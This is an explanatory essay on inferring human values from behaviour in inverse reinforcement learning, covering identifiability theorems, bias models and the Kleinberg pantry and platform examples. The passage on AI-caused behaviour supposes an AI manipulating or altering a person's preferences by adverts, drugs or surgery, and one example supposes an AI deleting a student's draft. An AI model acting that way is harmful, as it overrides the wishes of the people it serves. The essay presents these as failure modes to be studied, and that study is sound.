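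The complexity of human error isn't enough by itself, because Joan's policy is complicated too, and every compatible pair has to reproduce it. The reasonable pair must also need information that isn't in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann think it does, since people who see the same behaviour disagree about what is rational. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Even the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values. A description of Joan's mistakes would therefore contain information about whoever judged them to be mistakes.

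They also observe that people have tried for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality and have failed. This is weaker evidence, since a short method may exist that nobody has found. The argument from disagreement seems better, but it casts some doubt on whether there is a single correct pair for the AI to find.

Measuring simplicity differently doesn't appear to help much. Penalising explanations that need a lot of computation would count against the greedy pair, which has to consult Joan's policy once for every action it compares, but not against the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function still allows a reward of zero, and limiting only the complexity of the planner still allows a greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three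 of the absurd pairs above, but it would still allow hybrids, such as one in which Joan wants nothing on weekdays and, at weekends, wants to do exactly what she does.

The anonymous reviews of the submitted draft, published by NIPS (2018), were mixed. One reviewer complained that the draft made strong claims about human behaviour without testing any humans, and said that existing methods perform well even though they can't guarantee finding the true reward. Another praised the paper's quality and originality. A third thought that the regret theorem was essentially Everitt's, and that the draft had not justified its assumption that the reasonable pair remains complex even to someone who knows the policy. This reviewer also wanted a limit on the length of the wrapping code, because if the code is long, a great many pairs are within that distance of the simplest one, and being among them means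 little. After reading a reply, the reviewer was convinced by the explanation of the assumption and raised the paper's score, but still advised emphasising simplicity more, since that was where the novelty was.

### Alice's poker hand

Ordinary behaviour can be ambiguous about what a person values, even if we rule out implausible explanations, such as that she hates everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice playing Texas hold 'em against Bob. Alice has two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is very unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice can call and compare hands, or fold and let Bob win.

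In a hand of cards against Bob, Alice may want to win money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win a lot of hers. The reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other in this hand.

| | Alice expects to win | Alice expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice wants money** | She calls | She folds |
| **Alice wants to please Bob** | She folds | She calls |

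Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. Her call rules out two of the four possible combinations of what she wants and what she expects, but the remaining two differ in both. To conclude that she wants money, an observer has to assume that she is judging her chances by the cards and not by Bob's manner.

Seeing more of Alice's behaviour would help in practice. Her choice in a hand where she knew Bob's cards, for example, would be much more revealing. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but argue that we make many normative assumptions whenever we read other people this way. For instance, Alice might play to win early in the evening because she thinks Bob will enjoy a final victory more against a strong opponent. Asking her might not settle the matter, since people often have reasons to mislead each other about poker and romance. Inspecting how she reached her decision might work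 better, which is one attraction of reading values directly from the mind.

Economists face a version of the same problem even when people are fully rational. Rawat and Rust note that choices depend on rewards, on beliefs about what each action will lead to, and on how heavily a person discounts the future. By their count, the earlier problem with 10 states and 3 actions then has 321 unknown numbers, and the behaviour still gives only 20 numbers from which to infer them.

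Analysts can make progress when they already know what someone wants. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, which assumes that a server wants to win the game and uses this to work out what he believes about serving in each direction. That assumption is safe in professional tennis, but analysts can't assume what Alice wants, because that is what they are trying to find out.

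### People read each other all the time

A friend watching the game might well know what Alice was trying to do. People constantly infer each other's wants, often correctly, which can make the theorem seem wrong.

There is experimental evidence of this ability. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* reports that a formal model of working backwards from choices predicted what participants concluded about others' preferences after seeing their choices. In one experiment, participants did not expect the choosers to maximise utility perfectly. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, note that people can recognise a goal even when someone fails to reach it, and they built a system that does something similar. Their system assumes that the person plans only a little way ahead, acts, and then plans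 again. This is an assumption about how the person plans, and the theorem does not rule out that an observer who makes such an assumption can succeed.

Armstrong addresses the objection in an Alignment Forum post, *Is my result wrong*. He suggests that people have something like an empathy module for estimating what others want, and a prediction module that uses the estimate to predict what they will do. He thinks these modules are much the same in everyone because "evolution is colossally lazy". Two people who watch Joan will therefore reach similar conclusions about her, and Joan will probably agree with them, since she uses a similar module on herself. Their predictions also tend to come true, because the two modules evolved together.

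On this account, people can infer preferences from behaviour because they share assumptions that they did not learn by observation. An AI without those assumptions could predict Joan's behaviour just as well and infer entirely different preferences. Armstrong concludes that the theorem and the objection are both correct.

Armstrong gives the example of programmers building a detector for clickbait, articles that people click on but wouldn't really want to read. The programmers collect examples and adjust the system until its classifications look right to them. At both stages they are supplying their own judgements about what readers want, though it may feel like routine debugging. Armstrong doesn't object to this where people's judgements agree, but he expects it to generalise badly, because the empathy module works only on fairly typical humans in fairly typical situations. By his standards,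 seventh-century China and the aliens in *Star Trek* are both quite typical, compared with the minds that could exist. Powerful AI could produce far stranger situations than either.

A reader of the post objects that the theorem never connects "values" to anything observable. If a reward function is just a label attached to a person, no evidence bears on it, and we could never find evidence that people don't value making paperclips. The reader compares values to the files on a computer, which a purely physical description of the machine would also leave out. The reader roughly defines people's values as what their actions serve better than most of the alternatives would have.

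The proposal excludes some of the absurd descriptions of Joan. If she wanted nothing, no action would serve her values better than any other, and if she wanted the opposite of what she really wants, her actions would mostly serve her badly. But it doesn't exclude the greedy pair, in which Joan wants to do precisely what she does, because that pair fits the definition perfectly. The definition also serves as a normative assumption. Armstrong and this critic seem to agree that an AI needs a premise of this kind, but to disagree about whether it is part of the meaning of "values" or something we choose to add. This makes little difference to the person building the AI, because someone has to state the premise precisely either way.

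Armstrong and a commenter called Veedrac disagree more deeply in the comments on another post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. Armstrong claims there that "Joan prefers crisps" is an interpretation we adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the world. An AI could see every video feed on Earth, predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and in his view it wouldn't be wrong. Veedrac replies that we can assign numbers to temperatures in many ways, including backwards, but some things really are hotter than others. Similarly, Veedrac argues, even if reward functions are arbitrary, it doesn't follow that preferences are, because liking something is a real emotional state.

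Veedrac may well be right about this, but the argument relies on an inner state, so behaviour is no longer the only source of evidence. The argument is also most convincing for extreme cases, such as preferring a happy life to one of pure agony, and it is less clear that a single inner state determines what Joan thinks about crisps.

### Why the same ambiguity is harmless in physics

If the argument from simplicity worked, it would seem to work against physics too. We could describe the universe as an empty void with a single law that lists every event in history. This description needs hardly more code than the shortest program that generates those events, yet few people would conclude that Occam's razor can't help physicists find the laws of nature.

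*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post defending the result, responds with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist using this silly theory would predict as well as one using Einstein's. Two accounts of Joan's preferences can also predict exactly the same behaviour, but an AI may act very differently depending on which one it uses.

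A commenter on the post illustrates this with coffee and heroin. An AI might infer that someone who drinks coffee every morning would rather not, and drinks it only because she can't wake up without it. It might also infer that she wants heroin, because she would happily keep taking it once she started, and that she is mistaken not to try it. Both inferences fit everything she does. Most people would find the first plausible and the second appalling because they already have views about which desires count.

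The ambiguity extends to behaviour that the AI itself has caused. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can change what a person does, mildly through manipulative adverts or drastically through drugs or brain surgery. The person's policy includes what she would do after such treatment. That policy is compatible with the AI having overridden her preferences, but also with her being perfectly rational and now getting what she wants.

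An AI that thought the second reading very unlikely could still act on it if enough were at stake. Suppose that leaving the person alone is worth 10 on either reading. Changing her is worth 9 by her original preferences but 200 if the new desires are the ones that count, and the AI gives that second possibility a probability of 1%. The expected value of changing her is then 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91, which is more than 10, so the AI changes her. It has more reason to intervene if she isn't fully rational to begin with, because taking over her decisions could then serve even her original preferences better.

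### Unlimited data and computing power

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The AI must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because a real AI would have far less to work with, and he considers it wide open. He thinks it would be very hard to solve even if the person were making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

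The difficulty arises because people want AI to make better decisions than they do. If the aim were only to do as well as a human expert, an accurate model of the expert would be enough. To improve on Joan's decisions, an AI needs to know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to correct. Christiano therefore calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair". The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but this doesn't help separate the good parts of a person's decisions from the bad. A perfect model of Joan would predict that she will eat the crisps and complain about it afterwards, but it wouldn't show which of these is the mistake.

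Christiano accepts that inference from behaviour works in narrow domains, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. This fits the success of inverse reinforcement learning with taxi routes and Google Maps. He doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have many kinds of consequences.

He also doubts that knowing more about the brain would automatically provide the missing model. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI to pursue for them. Cognitive science might eventually supply a better answer, but he thinks it is much more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

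One reader suggests that when a person's preferences are unclear, the AI could default to protecting her ability to make her own choices, even if this predictably satisfies her preferences less well. That default may be sensible, but it is also a normative assumption, and someone who would rather make fewer decisions might reject it.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves see "no reason for despair". Assuming that people are rational apart from noise is too strong, and assuming only that the simplest explanation is right is too weak, but there are many assumptions in between. They hope that a few modest ones about planners and rewards, combined with enough data, would let an AI infer the rest. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, caution that, outside very narrow domains, no realistic model of how people's preferences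 produce their behaviour will ever be completely accurate. Whether modest assumptions are good enough therefore depends on how much a small error in the model of the person changes the inferred values.

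## Adding a model of human error

Most researchers who want to infer values from imperfect people start by assuming something about how people make mistakes. They describe a planner with human faults and then invert it, which means finding the reward functions under which the planner would have produced the observed behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that researchers can either add faults to the standard models by hand or try to learn the faults from data.

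### Joan's crisps with a bias

Suppose that, compared with fruit, a packet of crisps gives Joan 5 units of pleasure now and 6 units of discomfort tomorrow, when she wakes up feeling heavy. The crisps are worth 5 − 6 = −1, so she would be better off with the fruit. But at nine in the evening Joan gives tomorrow's discomfort only 60% of its full weight, which we can write as k = 0.6. The crisps then seem to her to be worth 5 − 0.6 × 6 = 1.4, so she eats them.

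An observer who knows about the 5 units of pleasure and assumes k = 1 will infer from Joan's eating crisps that they do her less than 5 units of harm, and will wrongly conclude that they are good for her on balance. An observer who correctly assumes k = 0.6 can infer only that the harm is less than 5 ÷ 0.6, or about 8.3 units. The correct error model therefore prevents the false conclusion, but it doesn't show whether crisps are good or bad for her.

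Knowing how often Joan eats crisps would help. Under the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, an apparent advantage of 1.4 means that she eats them on about 80 nights out of 100. An observer who knows this frequency and assumes k = 0.6 can recover the cost of 6 exactly. An observer who assumes k = 1 infers a cost of 3.6 and thinks that Joan gains 1.4 from every packet. The inferred value of the crisps turns from negative to positive as k rises past 0.72, so an observer who is only moderately wrong about Joan's bias will still conclude that she benefits from crisps and keep supplying them.

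Watching Joan choose in advance would also help. If she orders her snacks a day ahead, the pleasure and the downside are both in the future, and she gives both a weight of 0.6. The crisps then seem worth 0.6 × (5 − 6) = −0.6 to her, and she orders fruit about 65 times out of 100. Someone with k = 1 would lean the same way when ordering as when eating, so the reversal is evidence of a bias. But the observer still needs a normative assumption to treat Joan's order as the better guide to her values. It could instead suppose that she forgets during the day how much she enjoys crisps, in which case ordering fruit is the mistake.

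### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an early system of this kind. Its motivating example is someone who smokes every day but regrets smoking and wishes to quit.

They used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that arrives after a delay of d days gets a weight of, for example, 1/(1 + d). The weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Someone who discounts like this will prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On the thirtieth day, she will change her mind and want the $100.

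The discounting rule doesn't determine how a person plans for changes in her own priorities. In one example, she sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She is "naive" because she planned as if her later self would share her present priorities. A "sophisticated" person with similar tastes foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

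The algorithm considers many possible people, who differ in how much they like each place, what they believe about it, how steeply they discount, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how noisy their choices are. It calculates how likely each would be to walk the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most plausible ones. For the walk that ends at the doughnut shop, it infers either that the person's choices are very noisy or that she is naive and likes the café somewhat more than the doughnuts. A naive person would have resisted the doughnuts if she liked the café much more, and wouldn't have headed for the café if she liked the doughnuts better.

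A false belief could also explain why the person took the longer route. That route passes a noodle shop, and if the shop is closed, the person may have wanted noodles without knowing it was closed. We can't tell from the walk alone whether this happened or the person was deliberately avoiding the doughnuts, so the algorithm keeps both possibilities open.

In the most striking test, someone chose doughnuts on two walks and the café on one. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The algorithm of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, mainly because she seemed to go out of her way to avoid temptation on the walk to the café. When they showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54% said that she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result is compatible with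 an even split as well as with the majority they report.

In another experiment, 120 people who had seen evidence that the walker liked the café gave the highest ratings to explanations involving temptation. People who had no such evidence, and who wrote their own explanations, more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple liking for one shop. This supports the claim that people take systematic error into account when they interpret each other's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm finds true preferences, because the walkers were imaginary and success was measured by agreement with human judges. Evans and colleagues call for an alternative to that standard.

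### What a known bias still hides

Later work examined how much an observer could learn if it knew exactly how a person discounts the future. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on these steps, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so the person prefers it to going home, which is worth 0. Once she has joined, exercising becomes the immediate step, and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she prefers to go home.

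A naive person buys the membership and never exercises, while a sophisticated one foresees this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a "resolute" person, who sticks to her original plan and exercises. All three have the same reward function and the same discounting rule, so an observer who knows both still needs to know how a person deals with her own inconsistency to predict what she will do. The differences disappear under exponential discounting, where each extra day reduces the weight by the same proportion, because it is the only form of discounting under which the passage of time alone never reverses a plan.

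Their main result concerns an observer who knows the discounting rule, the noise and the type of person, and who has unlimited data. In nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, whatever the true reward function is, another one produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best policy for someone who discounts exponentially. The exception is when the two discounting rules agree on the first step. This is a problem because the point of modelling the bias was to work out what the person would do without it.

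For example, if the observer had not known that crisps gave Joan 5 units of pleasure, her evening choices would have revealed only that the pleasure minus 0.6 times the cost equals 1.4, even with the correct k of 0.6. A pleasure of 5 and a cost of 6 fit, but so do a pleasure of 2 and a cost of 1. She should avoid the crisps in the first case and eat them in the second. Seeing what she orders a day ahead would separate the two cases, but only if ordering has no value of its own to her, such as the enjoyment of feeling virtuous when she orders fruit.

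### Learning the errors from data

Joan probably has many biases besides this one, and researchers can't list them all. Assuming the wrong bias can also be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but loses sleep over it and misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take, but an AI that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

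They tried to learn the planner itself, using a neural network that takes a description of a maze and a reward function and outputs a policy. The impossibility theorem rules out doing this without assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar mazes. They also needed to rule out the interpretation that the person was trying to do as badly as possible. One version of their method was given the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations, learned the planner from those, and inferred the rewards for the rest. The other was given no rewards but started from a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

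The demonstrators were 12 kinds of simulated agent, some perfectly rational and others short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, each with and without random noise. The researchers measured how much of the possible reward an AI would obtain by acting on what it had inferred, and how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions in new mazes. The table gives the average reward over all 12 demonstrators and, as an example, the predictions for the perfectly rational one.

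| How the method treats the demonstrator | Share of possible reward | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes no errors | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumes only random noise | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learns both, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learns both, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

In the last row, the method did not assume that people are roughly competent. It made the best predictions but recovered almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. Researchers who chose a method by its predictions would therefore have picked the one that was worst at inferring what the demonstrator wanted.

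Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner beat assuming the wrong one, but that using a neural network as an approximate planner lowered the reward by more than the learning raised it. With a perfectly rational demonstrator, for instance, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the reward from about 87% to 98%. But when they added noise to the rational demonstrator, the exact planner's reward fell to 8.7%, because it assumed the wrong amount of randomness, while the learned planners still got about 90%. The network's inaccuracy is a limitation of 2019 technology and may matter less now, but better technology would not remove the need to assume that people are roughly competent.

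### People who are still learning, and people who look only a little way ahead

These models all treat a person's faults as fixed, but people also make mistakes because they are new to something. Someone exploring films may watch a dozen romances before finding out she likes thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, study an observer who tries to infer such a person's reward function as she discovers it.

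In one of their models, the only assumption is that the person's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find out what she likes best by predicting that she will repeat her last choice. In the simplest setting, its total loss exceeds hers by at most 1. But no algorithm is guaranteed to learn how much she values the other options. Intuitively, someone who ends up watching only thrillers gives little evidence of whether she mildly prefers them to comedies or can't stand comedies. An AI choosing for her on an evening with no thrillers would need to know which is true.

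A person who keeps making mistakes reveals more about her values than one who learns to choose perfectly, as long as her mistakes follow the noisy-choice formula. The paper's other model assumes that she follows this formula, using estimates of her own rewards that gradually become accurate. If the observer fixes β and the zero point, he can recover her reward function by counting how often she picks each option, with an average error that shrinks over time.

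Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the true rewards stay the same and that the person observes a reward after each choice. These assumptions seem reasonable for someone finding out whether she likes thrillers, but the model would be wrong if watching thrillers gave her the taste for them.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested a different refinement on real people. People look only some way ahead, and how far depends on the situation. Time pressure, for instance, can make their planning shallower. Standard methods assume instead that people add up rewards over the whole future. The new method trains several planners that share one reward function but count rewards directly over different numbers of steps. It then learns how likely the person is to use each planner in each situation.

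The data came from 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated motorway. On episodes that were not used to fit the method, it correctly predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9% for the standard method, and 71.8% of the drivers' actions, compared with 62.9%. Measures based on the inferred foresight also correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsiveness, which is some evidence that they reflect real traits.

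However, Kim and colleagues report that the reward function they inferred was consistent with the one from the standard method. A better model of how people plan improved the predictions without changing the conclusion about what people wanted. Perhaps the standard method had already inferred the reward well enough in these games, or both methods might make the same mistake, which better predictions would not reveal.

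### Why good predictions can hide a bad model

In statistics, a model is misspecified if no setting of its adjustable numbers makes it match the process that produced the data. Every model of Joan will be misspecified to some extent. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* compares using a misspecified model to fitting a straight line to part of a curve. The line may fit that part well, but a different part would give a different line, and no amount of data will make either line fit the whole curve.

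Values are harder to infer than curves because nobody observes them directly. Steinhardt's example is a shop that uses purchases to infer how much its customers like various drinks. Customers want cold drinks on warm days, but the shop has no record of the temperature. Its model may attribute the changes in purchases to something else that happens to vary with the temperature, or its estimates of everybody's tastes may become less certain. It may also treat customers as nearly indifferent between drinks, so that their switching looks like noise. Any of these can improve the fit to past sales while misrepresenting what customers want.

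Steinhardt suggests judging a model by whether it predicts well in many different situations, including ones that haven't happened. This test would catch any mistake about Joan's values that could show up in her behaviour in some situation. It couldn't distinguish between descriptions that predict the same behaviour in every situation, and someone would still have to find out what she would do in situations that never occur.

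One reader replies that a sufficiently capable AI wouldn't keep using a straight line, because it would try other kinds of model until one fitted. That seems right about curves, but different models of human error can fit the same behaviour equally well and still imply different values. Another reader wonders whether a perfectly predictive model of a person would have to include every neuron in her brain.

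### How much a wrong model matters

A small mistake about human error can lead to a large mistake about values, so a roughly correct model may not be enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) begins by showing this for a person who can choose from a continuous range of actions. Her behaviour can be as close as we like to the assumed model while the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

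To see how, suppose Joan can eat any quantity of crisps, and the observer has recorded her eating exactly 31.7 grams and then 28.2 grams. Suppose also that she behaves almost exactly as the observer's model assumes, except that under one particular reward function she is drawn to those precise amounts. The ranges around the two amounts are so narrow that this hardly changes her overall behaviour. But it makes the recorded data fit that reward function far better than the observer's model would suggest, so if that is her real reward function, the observer will miss it.

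Hong, Bhatia and Dragan think this is unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide with the observations. They then prove a more encouraging result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that as the reward for an option rises, an action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, making chocolate better should never turn her towards vanilla. Under this condition:

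average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average difference between the person and the model

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number c is larger when choices respond more sharply to rewards, which makes the guarantee stronger. Improving the model of the person also tightens the limit on the error. The condition doesn't always hold, and a simple navigation problem violates it.

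Their experiments mostly supported the encouraging result. When simulated agents were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, the error in the inferred reward grew in step with the error in the assumed model of the agent. The researchers also collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played. But the only unknown part of the reward was the position of the landing pad, which is much easier to learn than what someone values. Hong and colleagues also deliberately set aside the problem that several rewards can explain the same behaviour.

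Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how that work measures error. It uses the ordinary distance between the numbers in two reward functions, which can be very misleading. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for crisps are close together, but an AI would seek crisps under the first and avoid them under the second. Rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart, but they lead to the same choices if nothing else is at stake. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

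Joan's bias shows why this matters. An observer who assumes k = 0.75 infers that crisps cost her 4.8, but the true cost is 6. As its estimate of k improves, the inferred cost moves steadily towards 6, as the encouraging theorem leads us to expect. But until the estimate falls below 0.72, the observer still thinks that crisps are good for her, so the improvement doesn't change what it buys.

Some misspecification does no harm by this standard. A wrong β, for instance, changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, which doesn't matter to an AI acting only for Joan. But Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that a mistake about which options a person is choosing from is catastrophic in some cases. If there was no fruit in the house, we can't tell from Joan's choice of crisps whether she prefers them to fruit.

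The earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to describe exactly which errors each standard model can tolerate, but it could classify two reward functions only as equivalent or not. The 2024 analysis gives conditions for keeping the error below any chosen size. It also examines small changes to the observed behaviour and wrong values for parameters such as the discount rate. It concludes that inverse reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to misspecification, and that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors".

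The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because one looked for conditions that keep the error small and the other asked what can go wrong in general. The objection about distance seems correct for an AI that will act on what it infers. The encouraging experiments would be more persuasive if people had pursued several goals at once and the researchers had checked whether the AI chose well for them.

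### New situations and unknown beliefs

Even an observer who knows what someone wants may not be able to predict what that person will do when circumstances change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for AI agents, even under generous assumptions: the agent always picks what it expects to be best, it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in familiar conditions, and observers can see how well each decision turns out by the agent's own standard.

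In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. It must then treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. In the original data, 40% of patients were at that level without the second drug. The first treatment worked for half of these patients and the second for all of them. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond if a drug brought them to the same level, so any assumption the AI made about them would fit the data.

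Because of these patients, the AI's preference for the second treatment, measured as a difference in success rates, could be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8, so observers can't rule out either choice. Seeing the agent in more environments narrows the range. If the agent knows only that some part of its environment has changed, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

The results also depend on the link between the outcome that observers measure and the one the agent cares about. Bellot and colleagues show that if observers assume nothing about that link, behaviour again places no limit on what the agent might prefer in the new situation.

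People are probably harder to predict than these agents because they often have false beliefs, even about familiar conditions. If the crisps that don't cause heavy mornings arrive in the shops and Joan ignores them, she may not mind heavy mornings, or she may mind them very much and not believe the packet. An AI deciding whether to buy her the crisps has to find out what she believes as well as what she values. Asking her might be enough here, but she may have no firm belief about something she has never tried.

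### Borrowing assumptions from language models

Researchers might not have to write down a model of human error, because language models learn from large amounts of text in which people describe each other's wants, temptations and mistakes. Given a description of Joan eating crisps every night and complaining about it, a language model could generate the explanation that she finds them hard to resist, even if nobody had specified k.

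Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested how accurate these borrowed assumptions are. They asked several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict and to simulate people's choices between gambles, then compared the answers with a large set of real choices. The models' answers fit expected value theory, in which people pick the option with the highest average payoff, more closely than the real choices did. An AI doing Joan's shopping that made a similar assumption about time would set k too close to 1 and conclude that she wants the crisps.

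They also compared what language models and people infer from somebody else's choices, and found close agreement. People, too, tend to assume that others are rational when interpreting their choices. Agreement with human judges is therefore not good evidence that an AI has inferred someone's values correctly, since both may be making the same mistake. This also weakens the comparison that Evans and colleagues used to test their algorithm.

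The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may predict people's choices better. Developers could also train a model on records of real decisions until it reproduced human errors accurately, but they would then face Christiano's problem of telling which of those decisions were errors.

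## The gap between what people choose and what they endorse

People do not always choose what they would endorse on reflection, so an AI that predicts their choices well may still misjudge their values. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that people who build algorithms often proceed as if choices always matched what people endorse. They use the term "inversion problem" for any task of learning about a mental state, such as what someone likes or knows, from data that record only behaviour. To infer the mental state, the designer needs a theory of how it produces the behaviour.

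They compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to come back, and the crew can turn that time into a distance only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. More data about behaviour doesn't make up for not knowing how people make mistakes, just as more echoes wouldn't make up for not knowing the physics.

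### The smart pantry

Their main example is an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The manufacturer has good intentions, since it profits only if owners like the pantry enough to recommend it. The pantry reliably restocks milk and finds new foods that the owner turns out to enjoy. But the owner can't resist Doritos. He used to cope by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry replaces these with large bags and then orders more, and he eats them all. Its predictions are right every time, but he eats far more Doritos than he wants to.

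The owner's habit of buying small bags was good evidence of what he wanted, but he can no longer show this preference because the pantry now does the shopping. An AI that did Joan's shopping could also keep her from showing her preferences through what she buys if it learned only from what she ate.

Tiredness and mistaken expectations, like temptation, can cause inversion problems. Developers automating X-ray reading usually train an algorithm to predict what radiologists say, because an independent record of what was wrong with the patient is rarely available. But radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and after several healthy patients in a row they may feel that a sick one is due. The algorithm will copy these errors along with the radiologists' expertise. To correct for tiredness, developers would need to know how long each radiologist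 had been working, but according to Kleinberg et al., developers typically don't collect this information.

Designers also cannot simply ignore quick or thoughtless choices. People with a lot of practice in a predictable environment can do better by responding automatically than by deliberating. A designer therefore needs to know which choices are automatic and which of those go wrong.

### Longer visits and less enjoyment

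Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model the same problem mathematically for social media. The platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. After each post, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to continue. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app.

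The deliberate self gets an average value of v from each post until she has had enough. After each post, there is a probability q that she still wants more. Every post also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. On average she wants 1/(1 − q) posts, and then the impulsive self keeps her there for another p/(1 − p), which cost her time and give her nothing. This gives:

average posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

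average net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app. Suppose Joan has v = 1.6, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the platform tries different kinds of post.

| What the platform shows Joan | Posts per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with no pull on her impulsive self (p = 0) | 5 | 3 |
| Posts with some pull (p = 0.5) | 6 | 2 |
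| Posts with a strong pull (p = 0.75) | 8 | 0 |
| Posts with a slightly stronger pull than that | 0 | 0 |
| Posts with no pull that interest her for longer (q = 0.83) | 6 | 3.6 |

When Joan's visits grow from 5 posts to 6, the platform can't tell from their length whether she is getting more or less out of them. If it keeps making the posts harder to put down, her visits get longer until she suddenly deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when posts differ only in how hard they are to put down, the ones that produce the longest visits always leave the user with no net benefit.

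Posts that are harder to put down may also be better. Suppose that v = 1.6 + 0.8p. Joan's net benefit then rises from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls back to 0 when p reaches about 0.87, where her visits last 11.5 posts. Her net benefit therefore rises with the length of her visits up to 6 posts and falls after that. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who finds an empty bowl. If the bowl held salad, the host should probably refill it, but if it held crisps, the guests might prefer the host to move it elsewhere.

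The model treats the deliberate self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a normative assumption. It also assumes that Joan correctly estimates how much she will get out of a visit on average. If she were too optimistic, she would keep opening the app after it had stopped being worth her time, and the platform wouldn't even have her leaving as a warning.

### Paying to use a phone less

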